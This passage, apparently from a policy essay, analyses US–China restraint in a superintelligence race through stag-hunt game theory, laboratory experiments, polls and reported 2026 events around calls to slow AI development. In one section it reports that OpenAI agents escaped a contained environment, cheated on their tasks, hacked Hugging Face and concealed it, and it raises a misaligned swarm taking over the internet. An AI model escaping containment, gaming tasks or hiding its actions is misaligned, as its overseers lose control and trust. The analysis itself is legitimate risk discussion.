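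In the models' terms, the participants were arguing about L, the payoff of living under a dominant rival, and about how likely and how harmful a catastrophe would be. News of a Chinese crash programme did not settle the argument. But they advised only one side, and the script fixed China's decision, so nobody had to trust an opponent who might be lying. Six discussions are also too few to show how most officials would lean.

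The participants agreed that the government needed to be able to judge technical claims for itself. They couldn't easily tell whether China could reach AGI in 12 months, or whether the American company had built it. Those who believed that being first would be decisive wanted a response so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. An official who acted that fast without checking the claims might race against a rival that was exaggerating its progress.

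The scenario is one of nine in a series of two-hour exercises. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 sessions in a year and more than 1,400 hours of play, or about 13 players a session. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another scenario, in which players had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A rival's project could cause this sort of harm to a state that held back. A two-hour exercise is long enough to show what players disagree about, but too short for them to find out whether a rival keeps its word.

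### Stag hunts for money

Laboratory experiments are less realistic than these games, but they let researchers change one payoff at a time and count people's choices. Two players each choose between cooperating ("stag") and playing safe ("hare"), and the experimenter pays them according to both choices. A player who cooperates alone gets a small-scale version of the sucker's payoff.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) illustrates how much the payoff from choosing stag alone matters, using two otherwise identical games. In both, each player gets 1 if they both choose stag and 0 if they both choose hare, and a player who chooses hare while the other chooses stag gets −1. Choosing stag alone gives −1 in the first game and −100 in the second. To choose stag, a player needs to be 33% confident that the other will too in the first game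 and 98% confident in the second, where even slight doubt about the other player makes cooperation a mistake.

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten suggested in 1988 that people might settle on the *risk dominant* option, meaning the one that does better against someone who is equally likely to choose either option. Cooperation is risk dominant when the required confidence is below 50%. In the earlier AI example with a 20% chance of losing control, if life under a dominant rival is worth −1, holding back requires 40% confidence and is therefore risk dominant. If life under a dominant rival is worth −5, holding back requires 67% confidence, so racing is risk dominant.

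Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 players, who couldn't talk beforehand and changed partners between rounds. The table gives results for eight of the 14 sets of payoffs. The second column is the amount a player lost by cooperating alone instead of playing safe (P − S), divided by the amount each player gained when both cooperated instead of both playing safe (R − P).

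| Required confidence | Loss from cooperating alone | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 | 91% | 96% |
| 50% | 1 | 69% | 90% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 47% | 20% |
| 75% | 3 | 60% | 56% |
| 80% | 0.8 | 70% | 55% |
| 80% | 4 | 41% | 13% |
| 80% | 8 | 53% | 31% |
| 88% | 2.3 | 52% | 0% |

Players were fairly trusting at first. In the game in the bottom row, cooperation made sense only for someone at least 88% sure the other player would cooperate, yet 52% of players cooperated in the first round. That was too few, so those who cooperated earned less on average than they would have by playing safe, and by round eight everyone had stopped. In the game that required 50% confidence, 69% cooperated at first. That was enough for cooperation to earn more than playing safe, and the rate rose to 90%.

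Nearly all of the pooled data fit this pattern. In nine of the 14 sets of payoffs, fewer people cooperated in the first round than were needed to make cooperation worthwhile, and in all nine the cooperation rate had fallen by round eight. In the other five, it rose three times, stayed level once and fell once. So a group that starts with slightly too little confidence in each other can lose trust altogether. Two states racing to superintelligence might not get eight rounds. They would be more like first-round players, who often trusted a stranger and were often wrong to do so.

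*Playing safe in coordination games* (Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues, 2003) contributed 160 of the players, who never met the same partner twice. In one of its games the required confidence was 75%, and cooperation fell from 47% to 20%. Most of the players in the table's 50% row also came from this study. It concluded that people chose to cooperate more often than not. The researchers who ran a 1992 experiment with a required confidence of 80% had concluded that coordination always fails. The difference in payoffs explains part of this disagreement.

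### More than the required confidence

Risk dominance only roughly predicts what people do. Dal Bó and colleagues found that players cooperated more when cooperation was risk dominant, but that risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for most of them to cooperate. In one small experiment that required 67% confidence, nine out of ten players were cooperating by round eight. Results also varied between groups playing the same game. In the game with a required confidence of 75% and a loss of 3, every player was cooperating by round eight in some sessions, and no players were in others.

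The size of the possible loss seems to matter even when the required confidence stays the same. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck set the required confidence at 80% in three different games, with 64 players in each. When cooperating alone meant losing 0.8 times the gain from mutual cooperation, 55% of players cooperated in round eight. When it meant losing eight times that gain, 31% did. Another of the eight experiments may explain this, because its players cooperated much less when the payoffs from cooperating varied more widely compared with those from playing safe. Raising the stakes without changing that comparison made no difference.

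Caution could make restraint less likely, since a state that holds back against an AI rival is exposed to some terrible outcomes. A cautious official might refuse to hold back even when the rival was trustworthy enough to make it the better choice. But racing is less safe than choosing hare in a laboratory stag hunt. A player who chooses hare gets a modest payment whatever happens, while a state that races to superintelligence might lose control of it. A cautious official would therefore want to race or to stop depending on whether they thought mainly of domination by the rival or of losing control of the AI.

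A general dislike of risk doesn't seem to explain why people play safe. Some of the experimenters paid players in chances to win a lottery, which in theory makes people neutral about risk, but this had no consistent effect on cooperation. The players' difficulty was not knowing what the other person would do, which supports Katzke and Futerman's emphasis on inspection and surveillance.

Cooperation was also more common when the same two people were likely to meet again. This explains some of the differences between experiments among the games that required 80% confidence. The United States and China deal with each other constantly, so experiments with changing partners may underestimate how much they could cooperate. Unlike these players, governments can also talk before they choose.

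Experience with similar games also helps people cooperate. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a series of related stag hunts instead of repeating a single one. Whenever a group settled on one way of playing, it was cooperation, as in an earlier experiment. This suggests that two governments might do well to start with smaller agreements, perhaps on reporting AI accidents, before trying to halt superintelligence. But presenting several decisions at once may have the opposite effect. Dal Bó and colleagues asked people to play 16 stag hunts simultaneously. When cooperating required a middling level of confidence in the other player, these people cooperated less than players in the earlier experiments, who faced one game at a time.

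These experiments involved individuals playing for small sums. A player who trusted the wrong person lost a little money and usually had another round in which to be more careful. The experimenter also told everyone the payoffs, whereas American and Chinese officials don't know theirs and may not agree on whether they are in a stag hunt at all. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of an effect than of its size. A worse sucker's payoff makes people less willing to cooperate, but a cooperation rate of 31% or 90% in a laboratory is not an estimate of the odds that Washington or Beijing would hold back.

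### What the public says about slowing down

Opinion polls at least concern AI itself, and most Americans favour caution. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but Roussel and colleagues note that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the result. In 2023, about 60% of people backed a six-month pause in AI development, and 43% told the polling company YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction.

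More recent polls have found similar views. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would "destroy humanity" someday. In February 2026, 63% told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly.

| Poll | Date | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | At least somewhat concerned about AI causing extinction | 43% |
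| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | No superintelligence until demonstrably safe and controllable | 64% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| Pew | February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |

Respondents answered different questions, so the table doesn't show a trend. Agreeing that a dangerous technology should be safe before anyone builds it is also easier than accepting the delay. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want it to slow down slightly or to stop.

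None of these views depends on what China does. Two voters might both want the United States to wait until superintelligence is safe, one even if China went ahead and the other only if China waited too. They would give the pollster the same answer, but only the first is willing to risk the sucker's payoff. Support for restraint in general shows that people prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, a preference that players have in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

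Opponents of a moratorium focus on this gap. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied to the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition by writing that stopping unilaterally would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As Roussel and colleagues recount, it pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. A voter could accept that argument and still be among the 64%.

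A survey experiment can separate the two kinds of supporter. Researchers randomly assign respondents to be told either that China has agreed to slow down or that it has refused, then ask whether the United States should slow down. The difference between the groups measures how much support for slowing down depends on what China does. The wording can also affect the answers, because "falling behind China" brings domination to mind, while "an unsafe race" brings up loss of control. Some respondents who say the United States should keep going might dread Chinese rule, while others might doubt that American restraint would prevent a disaster.

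American polls may also matter to Chinese officials, who have to guess whether the United States would keep to an agreement after its next election. Broad public support for caution gives them some reason to think it would. But they know that people can tell a pollster they want to slow down without giving anything up, and that American voters might change their minds if they heard that China was cheating.

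## What governments and companies did when asked to slow down in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, as Mok (2026) recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of its main rivals had agreed with him. The American and Chinese governments then had to say how much restraint they thought they could risk, a question that pollsters leave out. Their answers are some evidence of how dangerous they think restraint is, though everyone involved also had other interests at stake.

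### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now does so much of the work of building its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe, and that in six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

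Under the "pacing" he proposes, companies would keep training models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

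In a passage that Bauschard (2026) discusses in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also argues that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He writes that those projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" and that, even if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

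That sentence contains both parts of the sucker's payoff, the chance that the rival loses control and the chance that it wins and dominates. The fear of domination supports his limit, but the fear that a Chinese project would lose control supports it only if American projects would be safer, since otherwise an American victory carries the same risk. Amodei assumes they would be, but the incident that alarmed him happened at an American company, and he says similar, less severe ones have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

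### What a nine-month lead would buy

If the United States were nine months ahead, it could stop completely for nine months or work at half speed for 18 months before China, at its present pace, caught up. Amodei's rule allows at most this nine months of delay. A government that wanted to keep a three-month lead could delay by only six months.

But nobody knows exactly how big the lead is. Nine months is a generous estimate, since some measurements put it at four months or less. The table shows where the United States would stand after stopping for nine months if its assumptions were wrong. The cases are invented, and the distances are in months of progress at the usual American pace.

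| True lead at the start | China's pace during the halt | American position after nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Unchanged | Level |
| 9 months | Half as fast | 4.5 months ahead |
| 9 months | 50% faster | 4.5 months behind |
| 5 months | Unchanged | 4 months behind |
| 5 months | 50% faster | 8.5 months behind |

If the United States halted, China might slow down because much of its progress depends on copying American models, or speed up because its leaders saw a chance to get ahead. The United States could limit the damage by continuing to measure the gap. If China went 50% faster, it would close a nine-month gap in six months, and the United States could start again while the two were level. But if American information about Chinese laboratories were three months old, the United States wouldn't learn this until the ninth month, when it would already be behind. And if AI is already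 speeding up its own development, as Amodei says, being a few months behind would matter more at the end of the halt than at the beginning.

The delay also has a downside even if everything goes to plan, because a level race is harder to win. Take the payoffs used earlier, with winning worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −10, and a 20% chance that whoever gets there first loses control. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning with a nine-month lead and a 50% chance in a level race. Using up the lead is then worthwhile only if the extra time cuts the chance of losing control from 20% to about 15% for both countries. If China learns nothing from the delay, the United States has to cut its own risk to about 11%.

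So whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how well companies use the time, as Amodei himself stresses, and on whether China can use what they learn. It's a plausible trade-off if a year of safety research would halve the risk, but a bad one if it would make little difference.

### What Anthropic did alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) repeats that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not be first. He proposes legislation based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development more generally.

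By then Anthropic had given six staff of the evaluation group METR employee-like access. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports, according to its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards following the whole framework, which it hopes to formalise over time.

Embedded evaluators do little on their own to slow a company down. They still support restraint, because no competitor will trust a slowdown that nobody can check. But the arrangement would reassure OpenAI more than it would reassure Chinese officials, who would have to take the word of an American organisation working inside an American company.

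Anthropic has thus gone furthest alone on the steps that slow it least, and has made the steps that would slow it more depend on others. That is what one would expect of a company that thought holding back alone had serious drawbacks. It also fits Anthropic's position before September, when its policy paper *2028* described the main task for the United States as not squandering its advantage.

### The companies that agreed

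Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that his company had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call* (Gupta, 2026). Elon Musk also backed the proposal, and Martin reports that Google's AI leaders did the same within 24 hours.

Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, since none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't take advantage. Many of their employees had already asked for coordination rather than for their own employer to slow down alone. In July, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies called on the American government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the American think tank IFP.

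Their bosses also had money at stake. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed slowing down. A rule that slowed every company equally would protect the leader's position and might also save it from stricter regulation. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't think the industry should police itself. A slowdown would also hurt the leader, though. AI shares fell after the companies' statements, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's own share offering. That delay is better evidence of worry than a post agreeing with a competitor, because it could hurt OpenAI.

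None of this shows what the companies think of a Chinese victory. They were mainly concerned about each other, and American courts and the American army still protect a company that loses to a domestic competitor.

### Washington's reasons for refusing

House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress had to resist "some sort of emergency moratorium" (Phifer, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, 2026). He wanted the companies to meet lawmakers and work out the right balance. He said he rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us" (Fox News, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026).

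Amodei had not proposed a moratorium. Johnson's remark also resembles Nicholson's memorandum on the Seistan railway, in which Nicholson considered every outcome except the one where neither side built. China can overtake the United States during a moratorium only if China keeps developing AI, and Johnson didn't discuss whether it would. The same report quotes Amy Kremer, a prominent Republican critic of AI data centres, who wanted guardrails for children, workers and national security but also wanted to make sure China didn't win.

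NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported that President Trump's first response was to call the dire warnings exaggerated and say that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen. This objection differs from Johnson's and is a more serious obstacle to an agreement, because someone who fears China can still accept a slowdown that China joins, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to accept even a mutual one. With the payoffs used above, mutual restraint beats racing alone only if the chance of losing control is above about 9%, and Trump's remarks suggest that he would put it lower.

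Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the United States and the world. Amodei, who was asking the administration to slow down, quotes this judgement with approval. He and the administration disagreed mainly about the risk of building superintelligence at all.

Outside government, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) praised the president's instincts on AI and opposed the plan for the reason given in its title. If the companies measured the American lead correctly and slowed by no more than that lead, China would catch up but not win. If they measured it wrongly, China could gain more, as the earlier table shows.

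Bauschard criticizes the proposal from the opposite direction. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A lead might be in models, robots, hacking or factories, and one country needn't lead in all of them. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when a specific difference in capability lets one side do something the other can't counter. For example, China might be able to attack American weapons systems through software flaws that American AI couldn't find or repair. Amodei mentions drones but doesn't explain how a better model would lead to a larger or better air force.

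Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI would obey its government. This criticism is less convincing, because Amodei's sentence covers both possibilities. But he gives no probability for either, so readers can't tell how much of the "grave danger" is domination and how much is a Chinese accident. An official would need to know this, because sharing safety research with China helps prevent accidents but may make domination more likely.

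### Xi, Qiushi and the charge of containment

Some Chinese experts saw Amodei's proposal as an attempt at containment, and they had reason to be suspicious. His plan combines international coordination with continued export controls on chips, and he claims as an advantage of pacing that it needn't sacrifice the American lead. To Beijing, this could look like an offer to make the race safer while keeping China in second place. Unlike the cautious China in the simulation game, which had nothing to offer, the United States could have offered access to chips, but Amodei wanted to withhold it.

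In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published an article on an intelligence explosion, the runaway process that Amodei calls recursive self-improvement. The subject had evidently become respectable among party theorists. It's hard to infer what the leadership will do, though, because an official who believes in an intelligence explosion might fear losing control of it or fear that the United States will start one first.

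Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said there that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, records an agreement to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xi added that the priority now was to take concrete action on what the two leaders had already agreed.

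Xi has little to lose by taking this position. China is behind, and a state that is likely to lose a race gives up less by agreeing to stop it. Calls for coordination also make American chip controls look unreasonable. He may still be sincere, but his words would be better evidence of that if China were ahead, or if it offered inspectors access to its largest data centres.

### What the two governments did

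During Xi's visit to the United States in September, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei welcomes a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A working hotline between rivals might prevent a delay like the one after the Medicare breach, if the side at fault were willing to use it.

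On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House now calls "super intelligence". Its internal controls, audits and board oversight are all voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

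The Shenzhen meeting produced a little more. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. If both sides keep the military promise, neither will let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, but the promise doesn't affect how fast either country develops AI.

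The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders held hands and praised their relationship but left the chip dispute unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would test that goodwill.

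| | What they said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Companies must slow the pace of progress | Admitted outside evaluators |
| **American government** | The warnings are exaggerated, and global rules would be harmful | Signed a voluntary accord with companies, agreed to a safety channel with China, tightened chip controls |
| **Chinese government** | The two countries should coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control | Agreed to the channel and to human involvement in military decisions |

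Nothing in the right-hand column requires American companies to develop AI more slowly, and they went on releasing stronger models. Only the chip controls directly affect the speed of development, and they slow down China. The American government acted as if a Chinese lead would be damaging and an American slowdown would do more harm than good.

We can't infer from this a value for L, the payoff of living under a dominant rival, because a president who thinks L is mild but loss of control almost impossible would act the same way as one who takes the danger seriously and thinks L is unbearable. The president might also have been thinking of the economy. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American national income in 2027, so a slowdown could hurt voters well before any superintelligence arrived.

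### Does the rival race because you do?

People who warned that China would overtake a slower America assumed that China's pace was fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this assumption, arguing that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race. A government may be racing mainly because it fears coming second, and that fear fades if the leader slows down. The rival may also have reason to raise its estimate of the risk if the country with the best models and the most to gain decides that they are too dangerous to improve quickly.

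The effect needn't be large to change the answer. Using the same payoffs as before and a 20% chance of losing control, the table shows how likely the rival must be to reciprocate restraint for it to be the better choice. The calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum.

| Chance that the rival holds back if one races | Chance needed if one holds back (losing worth −1) | Chance needed if one holds back (losing worth −5) |
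|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29% | 40% |
| 20% | 34% | 48% |
| 40% | 40% | 56% |

The figures drop from 40% and 67% when the rival's choice is fixed to 29% and 40% when the rival would certainly race if the other state did but might respond to restraint. People who dread Chinese domination therefore have the most reason to find out whether China is reacting to the United States.

Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons did not persuade the Soviets to do the same, which is one reason not to assume that a rival will follow when a state holds back.

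Alibaba is pursuing superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues aren't sure that the Chinese government is. Astral Codex Ten recommends that the United States preserve its advantage in computing power, protect its secrets from spies and compete hard on applications. These measures defend against a country that aims to copy good models and use them everywhere, rather than to build superintelligence first. If that is China's aim, a United States that held back would only need to avoid drawing China into a race to superintelligence, rather than persuade it to leave one.

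Official statements about superintelligence have become harder to interpret. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so a president who uses the term now may mean any artificial intelligence, including chatbots. Trump said after Shenzhen that they had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, according to BigGo Finance, but he didn't define it.

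An American lead can also provoke a rival. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. An American slowdown would delay the point at which AGI seemed close and reduce the pressure on Beijing to act. But a Chinese government that had given up hope of catching the United States might try harder if the gap began to close.

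American restraint could slow Chinese AI development without persuading anyone in China to hold back. The Substack post *America First* speculates that coordinated pacing by American laboratories would probably also slow open models elsewhere, because these depend partly on American progress, and that the American lead might therefore survive. It adds that companies might release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to develop them internally at nearly full speed. That would preserve the lead but defeat much of the purpose. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without having been publicly released, and Chinese officials who suspected hidden progress would have no reason to reciprocate.

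The events of the autumn don't show whether restraint by one state would lead another to follow, because neither state tried it. Among companies, Amodei's statement drew agreement from his competitors within a day, but agreeing required little of them and they had already been discussing the matter.

### Buying restraint with trade

A state can also try to change its rival's incentives. In October the law professor Peter Salib proposed that the United States threaten trade measures to obtain a mutual slowdown. The threat would make it more expensive for China to race while America held back, so America wouldn't have to rely on trust or its own example.

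The size of the trade threat needed to restrain China depends on how dangerous China thinks superintelligence is. Suppose China's payoffs mirror the American ones and it sees only a 5% chance of losing control. Racing against a restrained America is then worth 0.45 to China and mutual restraint is worth nothing, so the trade losses would have to be nearly half the value of winning. If China puts the chance at 20%, it already prefers mutual restraint and only needs to believe that the United States will hold back too. A trade penalty of 0.5 would reduce the confidence China needs from 40% to 32%.

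The threat of trade sanctions works only if the United States actually holds back too. If China expects the United States to race, it will fear domination more than tariffs. The threat would also have little effect on a government that expected superintelligence to bring control of the world. It would work better if China mainly wants AI for economic growth, because lost trade would offset some of what it hoped to gain by racing. China could retaliate with trade measures, and the United States would need to detect cheating early enough for sanctions to hurt before the race was over.

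In Shenzhen, the two governments were using trade for other purposes. According to BigGo Finance, they discussed cutting tariffs on roughly $60 billion of trade and increasing Chinese purchases of American farm products, and they agreed to keep a trade truce that was due to expire in January.
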